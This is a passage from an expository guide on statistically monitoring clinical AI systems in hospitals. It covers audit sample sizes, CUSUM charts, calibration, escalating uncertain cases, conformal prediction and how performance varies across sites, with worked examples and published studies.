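A single planned test needs even more cases than the CUSUM chart does on average. To tell a 2% failure rate from 1%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, a hospital must audit about 800 cases, which takes eight months at 100 cases a month.

| Rise to detect | Cases for one planned test | Average cases to a CUSUM alarm | Average wait at 100 audits a month | Average wait at 1,000 a month |
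|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% to 2% | 800 | 590 | 6 months | under 3 weeks |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 5,900 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 80,000 | 59,000 | 49 years | 5 years |

Audits of 100 cases a month are therefore of little use for detecting a change in the rate of the rarest failures. A hospital has to investigate each of these failures instead, pool its data with other hospitals or keep testing the software on scripted cases.

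Larger audits also bring false alarms sooner. At 1,000 cases a month and a normal failure rate of 1%, a threshold of 3 would give a false alarm about every seven months. Raising the threshold to 5 lengthens that interval to about five years, and the hospital still detects a doubling of the failure rate in five weeks on average. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* also stresses that charts have to allow for differences in how many patients hospitals treat.

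The delay exposes patients to more failures. If the software handles 5,000 cases a month, a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% causes about 300 extra failures in the six months that an alarm takes on average.

All these figures depend on reviewers recognising every failure. Reviewers might notice 60% of failures at first but only 30% later, as they become less careful. If the true failure rate doubles from 1% to 2% over the same period, they will record 0.6% both before and after, and the chart will show no rise. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a CUSUM chart to detect a similar problem with AI judges. It tracks how often clinicians disagree with the judge in random audits.

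### Separate tests for the data and the performance

Because correct answers are scarce, some researchers argue for treating a change in the input data and a loss of performance as separate hypotheses, each with its own statistical test. Testing the inputs for change requires no correct answers, so a hospital can do it every week and save its experts' time for testing performance.

A hospital can test whether the inputs have changed by taking 1,000 X-rays from before release and 1,000 from last month, and measuring how different the two sets are. A computer then splits all 2,000 images at random into two new sets and measures the difference again. It does this 1,000 times to show how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. If fewer than 5% of the random splits do, the inputs have probably changed.

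For the performance test, the hospital decides in advance how much worse it will let the software become, then checks a sample of outputs against a reference standard. It can compare the results with those from before release or with a fixed minimum.

The main argument for keeping tests for changed inputs separate from tests for a rise in failures is that neither result implies the other. A new scanner may change every image without causing extra failures, and a hospital that treated the change as a loss of performance might retrain or withdraw good software. With the dangerous drug combination, the failure rate quadruples even though the inputs stay the same. Formal tests also have a known false-alarm rate, unlike many informal measures of drift.

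Reviewers can establish the correct answer for fewer cases if they concentrate on those likely to fail. In the earlier example of 10,000 renewals, the software was wrong in 10% of those a pharmacist had queried. Reviewing about 70 queried renewals would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate, whereas detecting a doubling from 1% across all renewals would require 800. But the failure rate could rise among routine renewals without rising among queried ones, so the hospital still needs a random sample.

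Checking software against only a few known correct answers can also give false reassurance. With 100 audited cases and an alarm at four failures, the performance test has only a 14% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. If software passes whenever the test finds no loss of performance, software whose failure rate has doubled in this way will usually pass. For autonomous systems, it would be safer to require the latest audits to show that the failure rate is still below its limit.

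Even supporters of these tests accept that gradual declines remain hard to detect, especially in small groups of patients. They also say their framework doesn't yet cover language models, whose answers can vary from one run to the next.

### Too many tests, late answers and ignored alarms

Suppose a hospital follows 20 findings on chest X-rays and tests each one for both a rise and a fall. If every test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, we would expect two false alarms among the 40 tests if nothing had changed. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but slow detection. With ten CUSUM charts instead of one, raising each threshold from 3 to 5 keeps the total number of false alarms about the same, but the average wait to detect a doubling of the failure rate rises from 590 to 1,100 cases on the affected chart.

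Delays in confirming diagnoses add to this wait. If it takes a year to learn whether a discharged patient had cancer, and another six months of audited cases to raise an alarm, the software will have been failing more often for 18 months by the time anyone knows.

Hospitals can judge the software against substitutes that are available sooner than the correct answer, but each has a weakness. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests comparing the software's output with the radiologist's final report. When the software works autonomously, no radiologist writes a report. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that AI alone has reported as normal.

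Another substitute is to run a CUSUM chart on the inputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that did this with two sets of audio recordings for detecting COVID-19, tracking how much recent recordings differed from earlier ones. This gives an early warning without needing the correct answers, but it can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

Outcomes are harder to interpret when the software's warnings change treatment, as described earlier. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that hospitals should consider what to monitor as well as how to correct for this bias, because the options rely on different data and assumptions. It also recommends documenting for users how a monitoring procedure behaves. A good start would be to report the average times to a false alarm and to a true one.

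Detecting a rise in failures helps only if someone is responsible for responding. An interview study, *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, names this problem in its title. Its participants commonly reported drift, including a model that worked for one group of patients but not for others. Before release, the hospital should name a person who can suspend the software, and a deputy to cover absences.

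### What monitoring has caught and missed

Published accounts of monitoring in practice are rare. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. For one algorithm, which outlines arteries in the neck and brain, the share of runs that produced no output rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%.

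Specialists reported these failures one at a time, and each seemed unique. The team found the pattern only at its annual review. New CT scanners were producing larger images and thinner slices than the algorithm could handle. Without the algorithm's output, specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. A CUSUM chart might have shown the rise in failures earlier than the running average, which diluted the bad months with the good ones.

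The team at Mayo found two other problems by counting weekly runs, which a weekly email and control charts showed had fallen to zero for two algorithms. In one case, scans had stopped reaching the algorithm because the description attached to them had changed. Staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team fixed the routing. In the other case, a change to the hospital's systems had the same effect, and the team retired the algorithm because a suitable alternative was already in use.

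In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) detected a change much sooner, after about two weeks. They ran Google's mammography software silently at two NHS screening services in London, with thresholds set using data from 2016. The software was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After they adjusted the thresholds, the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

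The software could still tell cancers from healthy breasts as well as before, scoring 0.98 in both the earlier and newer data, where 1 is perfect. The old thresholds were too sensitive for the newer images and patients. If the software had been acting alone, many more women would have been recalled needlessly.

A rise in missed cancers would have taken much longer to find. The study covered 9,266 women, and screening found cancer in 73 of them. It takes about 70 cancers to detect a doubling of the miss rate from 10% to 20%, so almost the whole study would have passed before anyone could detect it. Kelly and colleagues also saw large differences from week to week, which made drift harder to recognise.

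A third study, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), tested a monitoring platform in a simulation. The researchers ran two commercial chest X-ray systems on stored images from two NHS trusts. They used CUSUM charts to track how often each system reported each finding, without checking whether the findings were correct. At one trust, the charts raised three alarms for one system and one for the other over 898 X-rays. Some of these alarms may be false, because the researchers ran many charts without correcting for the number.

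The other trust has no matching results because the platform deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it. Newton's Tree, which provides the platform, took part in the study, and the researchers disclose the loss. A hospital would need such data to investigate an alarm, so it should keep the data for much longer than 30 days.

The study also tracked whether clinicians accepted the systems' outputs. At one trust, the fitted acceptance rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. Luis and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the outputs with, so they couldn't tell whether the clinicians had learned when to trust the software or had stopped checking it properly. A hospital that monitors software through clinicians' overrides could mistake this kind of trend for an improvement in the software.

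It is difficult to say how often clinical AI gets worse. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but notes that the combinations came from several fields and don't give a rate for pathology software.

### After an alarm

Sibanda and Sibanda advise first checking that the data are accurate, since an alarm may reflect a recording error or a change in how staff count failures. For autonomous software, prior review should resume during this check. If the failure rate really doubles about as often as the chart gives a false alarm, about half of all alarms will be false, so it makes sense to start with a response that is easy to reverse.

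A hospital can also set two thresholds, as *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends. On the chart described earlier, a total of 2 could prompt extra audits and a total of 3 could restore prior review.

Some of the improvement that follows an alarm may be luck, as with updates made after a run of failures. For first-time mothers in Bristol, the rate was 0.93% before the first alarm and 0.95% before the second, then fell to 0.52%, below the normal 0.60%. Nobody had responded to the alarms, because Sibanda and Sibanda analysed the births only after they had happened. A hospital therefore needs a fresh random sample to estimate the current failure rate, and another to test any remedy.

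Investigators can find the cause of a rise by comparing failures by date, site, device, software version and patient group. In stored images that Kelly and colleagues examined, the software flagged 10.9% of mammograms from a newer machine and 6.3% from an older one by the same manufacturer, a difference that an overall rate would have hidden.

| Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|
| Recording error or a change in how reviewers count failures | Correct the data and restart the chart |
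| New scanner or image format | Restrict the software to equipment on which it has passed tests |
| Disease has become more common | Check whether missed cases still meet the limit, and keep prior review if they don't |
| New treatment advice | Send the affected cases to clinicians until the developer has updated and tested the software |
| Software update | Return to the previous version |
| No cause found | Keep prior review, and withdraw the software if a fresh sample still exceeds the limit |

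A new threshold is sometimes enough to correct the problem. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. However, a threshold that flags fewer healthy women can also miss more cancers, so the hospital has to check both false alarms and missed cancers. Retraining is slower, and *High Time for Pathology AI* treats it as an option after an investigation rather than an automatic response.

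Withdrawal is the right choice if the software could cause serious harm and restricting it or restoring review wouldn't prevent the harm. But switching software off can be dangerous too, as with the AI judge that blocks unsafe notes. If a hospital no longer has enough dermatologists to see everyone the software would have sent home, withdrawing it will lengthen the wait for patients who do have cancer.

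## Predicting which individual cases will fail

Monitoring can show that a system fails in 2% of cases, but not which patients are affected. Many systems produce a score for how likely each output is to be right. If the score is informative, a hospital can send low-scoring cases to a clinician and use the software's output for the rest.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To check it, a hospital groups audited cases with similar scores and compares the predicted number of failures in each group with the number reviewers found. The table shows this comparison for an invented system.

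| Stated chance of failure | Cases | Failures predicted | Failures found | Observed failure rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 6 | 30 | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 10 | 30 | 1.5% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 4% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 10% |
| Total | 10,000 | 86 | 200 | 2% |

The system is overconfident in every group. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between the stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is only 1.1 percentage points, even though patients in the most confident group have five times the stated risk.

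Recalibration corrects the scores without retraining the software. The simplest method replaces each stated rate with the observed one, so future cases scored at 0.1% count as 0.5%. Developers often fit a smooth curve instead, so that similar scores get similar corrections. Either way, they need to check the result on enough fresh cases to include a fair number of failures.

Recalibration leaves the cases in the same order of risk. If a hospital always escalates the riskiest 20%, it will escalate the same cases as before. But if it escalates every case with a predicted chance of failure above 1%, recalibration raises the share it escalates from 20% to 40%.

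A score can be well calibrated without being useful. If 2% of cases fail, a score of 2% for every case is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use it to decide which cases to escalate.

### Confidence in language models

An image classifier usually calculates a probability for each possible label. A language model writes text. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* notes that this text can sound confident even when the probabilities behind it are very uncertain. The obvious remedy is to ask the model how sure it is.

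In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, 6.0 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 with 6.3. GPT-4o had the highest, 12.7.

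Gemini 2.5 answered 90.4% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 9.4 points. Rating every answer as 100% certain would have given an error of 9.6 points, so its actual ratings were hardly better calibrated. The average error across models varied by specialty, from 4.1 points for skin disease to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. A hospital therefore has to test stated confidence on the task it wants to automate. Exam questions are a poor substitute because they list four possible answers, which real cases don't.

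A model's stated confidence can become useless on harder questions. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained two small models to state better-calibrated confidence about medical images. Their confidence still didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on questions that required several steps of clinical reasoning, though larger models may do better.

Researchers have also tried measures that don't rely on the model's own rating:

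- **Token probabilities.** These are the probabilities the model calculates for the words of its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found them better calibrated than stated confidence for every model it tested, though only slightly so for GPT-4o. Not every commercial product provides them, which is one reason for the interest in stated confidence, according to *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026).
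- **Repeated sampling.** The hospital asks the same question several times and treats consistent answers as a sign of confidence. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, models including o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were still overconfident by this measure.
- **Spread across possible answers.** *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* calculated confidence from the likelihoods that models gave to different sites in the brain where seizures might start. Adding examples of an epilepsy specialist's reasoning to the prompt raised average confidence by 21%. A threshold chosen with one prompt may therefore be wrong for the next.

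A developer can also tell the model to decline when it is unsure. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians more often declined to grade an answer as the questions became harder, but the two models that agreed best with the physicians never declined.

### Escalating the doubtful cases

In selective prediction, software decides only the cases in which its confidence passes a threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 analysis of when errors are harmful enough to justify the drawbacks of declining to answer. The next table shows the effect of different thresholds on the 10,000 cases above.

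| Share escalated | Failures among escalated cases | Failures left among automated cases | Failure rate of automated cases |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 200 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 10% | 100 | 100 in 9,000 | 1.1% |
| 20% | 140 | 60 in 8,000 | 0.75% |
| 40% | 170 | 30 in 6,000 | 0.5% |

Escalating the riskiest 20% of cases catches 140 of the 200 failures, whereas escalating a random 20% would catch only about 40 and leave the failure rate at 2%. Plotting the last column against the share of cases automated gives the risk–coverage curve, which shows how much automation a hospital has to give up for a lower failure rate.

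Each further reduction in the failure rate requires more clinician review. The first 1,000 escalated cases include 100 failures, but raising the share escalated from 20% to 40% adds 2,000 cases with only 30 failures. Escalating by this score also can't reduce the failure rate to 0.1%, because the 6,000 most confident cases all have the same score and 30 of them fail.

Escalation doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. If clinicians correct 60% of the 140 failures they receive, 56 remain. Adding the 60 failures among the automated cases gives 116 in 10,000, a failure rate of 1.2% for the whole service.

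A developer can make software look better by escalating more cases. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same share of cases answered. The last two rows of the table show the same system, so they are equally good by that standard.

Withholding a model's least confident answers can reduce errors. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), this often halved the error rate when language models judged scientific claims and biomedical research questions. An earlier mammography study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, measured the trade-off between workload and missed cancers at two thresholds. Letting AI report the lowest-scoring examinations as normal cut radiologists' reading by 17% but excluded 1% of the cancers from their review. A higher threshold cut reading by 47% but excluded 7% of the cancers.

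Some escalated cases need more information rather than a clinician. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates these from cases that do need a clinician, so a model can request a missing fact before it hands over the case. This would suit prescription renewals in Utah, where physicians sometimes wanted laboratory results that the software didn't have.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee of how often the set will contain the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps. For a skin-cancer system and a 90% guarantee, they would be:

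1. Collect a calibration set of, say, 500 images with confirmed diagnoses that the software has never seen.
2. Score each image as 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the software was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the 451st smallest, because 90% of 501 is 450.9, which rounds up to 451. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15, which is 1 minus 0.85.

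If the software gives a new lesion a 60% probability of being benign and a 25% probability of being melanoma, and splits the remaining 15% among several other diagnoses, the prediction set is "benign or melanoma". A hospital would then escalate the case.

The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same population as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 501 positions among the calibration scores. In 451 of those positions, or 90.02%, it is at or below the threshold. This is true however bad the software is, but Angelopoulos and Bates point out that poor scores make the sets useless. Software that guessed at random, for example, would have to list nearly every diagnosis.

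*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) explains why the guarantee doesn't justify automating every case in which the set contains only one diagnosis. Suppose a test has two possible answers, and the software lists both for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the other 10%. The set contains the right answer 90% of the time, which meets a 90% guarantee, yet every single-answer set is wrong. In the paper's tests, single answers were more accurate than the rest, but the method doesn't guarantee this. The paper recommends selective prediction for choosing which cases to automate.

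### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn and all the new cases drawn from the same population. It doesn't cover several things that a hospital might expect:

- **This calibration set.** A hospital draws only one, and luck affects the threshold. With 500 cases and a 90% target, the true figure will usually be between about 87% and 93%.
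- **This patient.** A set with a 90% guarantee doesn't mean that this patient has a 90% chance of a correct set. The chance may be nearly 100% for a typical mole and far lower for an unusual melanoma.
- **This subgroup.** Mehrtens and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 95% of patients are white. Sets that are right for 92% of white patients and 62% of black patients still meet a 90% target overall. In their real skin images, common moles exceeded the target while melanoma fell below it.
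- **A changed population.** In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a kidney-disease model with a 90% target met it on the original data. On patients from a different source, its sets contained the right answer only 22% to 25% of the time.

Subgroup failures seem to be common among the sickest patients. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) forecast test results for people at various stages of Alzheimer's disease. In 57 of 68 combinations of patient group, model and predicted outcome, a standard conformal method's intervals contained the true result less often than intended for the group they had chosen in advance as high-risk. In one cohort, intervals meant to contain the true results for 90% of visits did so for only 82.5% of visits by people with more severe dementia.

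Calibrating each group separately helps only if the group is large enough. With five calibration patients, setting the threshold at the highest score gives a success rate of 5/6, or 83%, so no finite threshold based on that group can reach 90%. A 95% target needs at least 19 patients, and a 99.9% target at least 999. Zhong and colleagues combined separate calibration with data pooled from several rounds of model fitting. This brought nearly every high-risk group up to its target, but the intervals for the people with more severe dementia had to be about twice as wide.

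A hospital that wants to discharge patients automatically would probably benefit most from a conformal guarantee for melanoma alone. It could calibrate on confirmed melanomas and choose a threshold that keeps melanoma in the prediction set for 99% of them. This needs at least 99 melanomas, and the guarantee is an average over all melanomas, so thin or unusual ones could be missed more often.

### Conformal risk control

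Conformal risk control extends the method from wrong sets to other kinds of loss, such as the share of a tumour that software fails to outline. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, require a loss that can only fall or stay the same as the threshold becomes more cautious. Failures that the software makes without a clinician meet this condition, because escalating a case can remove such a failure but can't create one. To keep them below a share *α* of all cases, the hospital escalates just enough of its *n* calibration cases to satisfy:

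(failures left among automated cases + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

With 10,000 calibration cases and a limit of 1%, at most 99 failures may remain. In the earlier table, escalating 10% of cases leaves 100 failures, so the hospital must escalate slightly more than 10%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut. They aimed to miss no more than 10% of each polyp's area on average, and missed 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. The average would be about the same if the software outlined nine polyps perfectly and missed the tenth completely, so a developer worried about missing whole polyps should count those instead.

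The formula divides by all cases, including the escalated ones. A hospital may care more about the failure rate among automated cases, which can rise as escalation increases. If 10 of 1,000 automated cases fail and the hospital then escalates 100 of the correct ones, the rate rises from 1% to 1.1%. The original method doesn't control a loss like this. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) study how to extend it to losses that can either rise or fall as escalation increases.

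A simpler approach is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on another. If 60 of 8,000 automated cases fail in the second set, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.93%. This approach needs a lot of data. If a hospital has only 500 test cases and escalates all but 50, the upper bound is 5.8% even if none of those 50 fail.

### The Ensemble Monitoring Model

Commercial software often gives no usable confidence score. One FDA-cleared tool that looks for bleeding on brain scans reports only whether it found any and where. To estimate confidence in its answers, Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford built the Ensemble Monitoring Model, described in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025). They trained five neural networks of different designs to do the same task as the tool. Each new scan goes to all five, and the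 more of them agree with the tool, the more confidence its answer deserves.

They tested it on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed bleeding.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All five networks agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |
| Total | 2,327 | 592 | 20.3% |

Escalating every scan with any disagreement would therefore catch 77% of the tool's errors, but radiologists would have to review 45% of the scans.

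Fang and colleagues proposed a narrower rule. A radiologist would take a closer look when the tool reported bleeding and at most two networks agreed, or when it reported no bleeding and none agreed. They estimated the rule's effects with bleeding present in 30%, 15% and 5% of scans. At 5%, their figures imply that for every 1,000 scans the rule would correct about 11 false reports of bleeding, with one or two needless reviews, and find about four missed bleeds, with 14 needless reviews.

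The researchers judged that when the AI found no bleed, the needless reviews outweighed the benefit, except where bleeding was common. But they weighted a needless review the same as a missed bleed, and many hospitals would probably accept 14 extra reviews to find four brain bleeds. A stronger objection is that the estimates assume radiologists are always right on review. No radiologist used the system during the test, and earlier studies of clinicians working with AI make that assumption unlikely to hold.

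The method also needs new networks and thousands of labelled scans for each new task. Fang and colleagues trained their networks on up to 18,370 scans and found that the benefit of more data began to level off after about 10,000. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a later policy brief (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), puts that point at roughly a quarter of the dataset, or about 4,600. The brief also reports that performance differed by gender, age and race, so the networks may need more data from some groups than from others.

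### Errors that all the models share

Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reported that the system failed to detect the tool's errors in only 4% of cases, a share of all scans. All five networks repeated 138 of the tool's 592 errors (23%). In 117 of those 138, the scan showed bleeding that the tool and all five networks missed.

If each network had independently repeated 40% of the tool's errors, all five would have repeated only about six of them. The networks fail together because some scans are hard for all of them. Fang and colleagues found that the shared errors mostly involved very faint bleeds, or tumours and calcium deposits that look like blood. They warn that a unanimous wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence.

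Language models have the same problem. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 deliberately difficult patient cases, and all seven failed 11 of them. In 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. The systems would fail far less often on typical cases, but hospitals most need a second opinion on difficult ones.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that all three models agreed on many of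 the high-risk errors made by three-model groups, and that models tended to be highly confident when they failed together.

### Auditing the cases that nobody escalated

A confident failure is a wrong output with a good score, so no escalation rule based on that score will catch it. Suppose that in the invented example a new scanner doubles the failures among the automated cases from 60 to 120 without affecting the scores. The software still escalates 20% of cases and clinicians find the same number of failures among them, so the service appears unchanged.

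The remedy is to audit a random sample of the automated cases and weight each failure as in the earlier audit of renewals. A 5% sample of the 8,000 cases would contain only about three of the original 60 failures, with a 5% chance of containing none, so the hospital should combine results from several months.

The sample has to include the cases with the highest confidence. At a hospital where 5% of scans show bleeding, the Stanford results imply that about 0.9% of the scans that all six models classify as clear would contain a bleed. That is lower than the 2.2% for scans that the tool alone classifies as clear, but no model would flag about 9% of all bleeds. Reviewers would have to check about 340 of the unanimously clear scans to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed bleed.

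Reviewers should see neither the software's answer nor its score. A hospital should not use another AI as the only reviewer, because it may miss bleeds on the same scans. Where possible, the hospital should also check whether the patient later returned with a bleed.

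## Predicting the failure rate at a new site or in a later period

Before a hospital has used a system, it must judge it by results from elsewhere. Those results usually come with a confidence interval, which doesn't forecast performance at a new site. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, offers a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its second version at four health systems. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. At the University of Michigan, the figure was 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 83%. At the other three, the figures were 85%, 90% and 92%, all above that interval.

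Michigan's interval is narrow because the study covered more than 32,000 hospital visits there. It allows for chance variation in which patients came to Michigan during those months, but not for differences between Michigan and other hospitals. Combining the sites doesn't solve this problem. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* explains that the confidence interval of a combined result describes how precisely we know the average, not how far individual sites lie from it.

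### The prediction interval

A forecast for a new site has to include the spread between sites. Statisticians usually calculate it with log-odds, which for a sensitivity *s* are ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)], because the result can't exceed 100% when converted back. A random-effects model assumes that the true log-odds at different sites follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ*. The interval then follows in three steps:

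1. Chance makes each site's measured result differ from its true value, with variance *v*. Weighting each site by 1/(*v* + *τ*²) gives an estimate of *μ*, whose standard error, SE, is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight.
2. The true value at a new site differs from *μ* with variance *τ*², and the estimate differs from *μ* with variance SE².
3. These two differences are independent, so their variances add up.

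The 95% prediction interval is therefore:

estimate of *μ* ± *t* × √(*τ*² + SE²)

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter proposed this formula in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (2009). The multiplier *t* is close to 1.96 when there are many sites and larger when there are few, because a few sites give a poor estimate of *τ*.

Suppose average sensitivity is 90%, which is 2.20 in log-odds, and *τ* is 0.5. If we knew both exactly, the interval would be 2.20 ± 0.98, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 77% to 96%. Among 600 patients with cancer, the software might miss between 24 and 137.

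In practice we have to estimate both numbers. The table assumes about 120 patients with the disease at each site.

| Sites tested | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for a new site |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 84% to 94% | 43% to 99% |
| 10 | 86% to 93% | 72% to 97% |
| 100 | 89% to 91% | 77% to 96% |

Testing more sites narrows the confidence interval towards a single point, but the prediction interval never becomes narrower than the real spread between hospitals. The same model gives the chance that a new site will fall below a set minimum, which may be easier to act on. If average sensitivity is 90% and *τ* is 0.5, about 5% of sites would have a sensitivity below 80%, and about 18% below 85%.

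The formula assumes a normal distribution, which is hard to check with ten sites. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that the 95% coverage is an average over many repetitions, so a particular interval may cover far fewer than 95% of sites. The new site must also resemble the old ones. Ten teaching hospitals that use the same brand of scanner give little basis for a forecast about a rural clinic that uses a different brand.

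### How much real systems vary

The first version of Epic's sepsis model has had more outside tests than most clinical AI. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, collected 11 results, nine of them from hospitals in one network. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the patient with sepsis higher between 54% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The combined figure was 65% (confidence interval 61% to 70%).

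The 11 results imply a prediction interval of about 49% to 78%, so a hospital adopting this model could have got anything from a useless tool to a moderately good one. Results from Epic's own tests at three sites had ranged from 76% to 83%, which barely overlaps with that interval.

The second version did better at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites, but four sites are too few for a useful forecast, and the formula gives an interval of about 48% to 98%. Large differences between sites remained even though each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients before launch. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alarm threshold at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

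Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital, and performs worse on the more complex patients at specialist centres. It also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then, who made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If a missing score counts as a failure, the sensitivity of 60% falls to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. How quickly staff take blood can therefore affect the failure rate as much as the model does.

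The accuracy of image-reading systems also varies between settings. According to *Implementing and evaluating a fully functional AI-enabled model for chronic eye disease*, the eye-screening system EyeArt had almost the same sensitivity in England as in an American study, but its specificity was 54.0% in England and 85.3% in the American study. Those figures correspond to 460 and 147 false alarms per 1,000 people without the disease. Different definitions of disease probably explain part of the gap. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes a chest X-ray system whose specificity ranged from 56.6% to 100% across five datasets at the same threshold.

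Reviews that combine different products give even wider intervals. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies and found an average of 91%, with a confidence interval of 89% to 93% and a prediction interval of 66% to 98%. Some of that spread comes from differences between models, so a hospital that has already chosen a product needs results for that product.

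Performance can also change over time at a single site. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* tested software that searches emergency department notes for signs of self-harm. Its sensitivity was 79% on notes from 2012 to 2017 and 76% on notes from the next four years at the same hospital. This fall of 0.17 in log-odds is much smaller than the spread of 0.5 between sites in the example above. Sensitivity dipped further in early 2020, but the four-year average does not show this.

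### Reweighting to the local mix of patients

Some of the variation between sites comes from differences in their patients, and a hospital can adjust for these. Suppose a trial of a sepsis model included 9,000 emergency patients, with a failure rate of 1%, and 1,000 ward patients, with a failure rate of 5%. At the hospital considering the model, 60% of patients are emergency patients and 40% are ward patients.

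| Group | Share in trial | Share at new hospital | Weight | Failures in trial | Weighted failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Emergency | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 90 | 60 |
| Ward | 10% | 40% | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | | | | 140 | 260 |

The trial's failure rate was 1.4%, but the forecast for the new hospital is 2.6%. The forecast's confidence interval is about 2.0% to 3.2%, and most of the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 ward patients, who now account for 40% of the estimate. As with the weighted audit described earlier, weighting cannot correct for a group that the trial left out.

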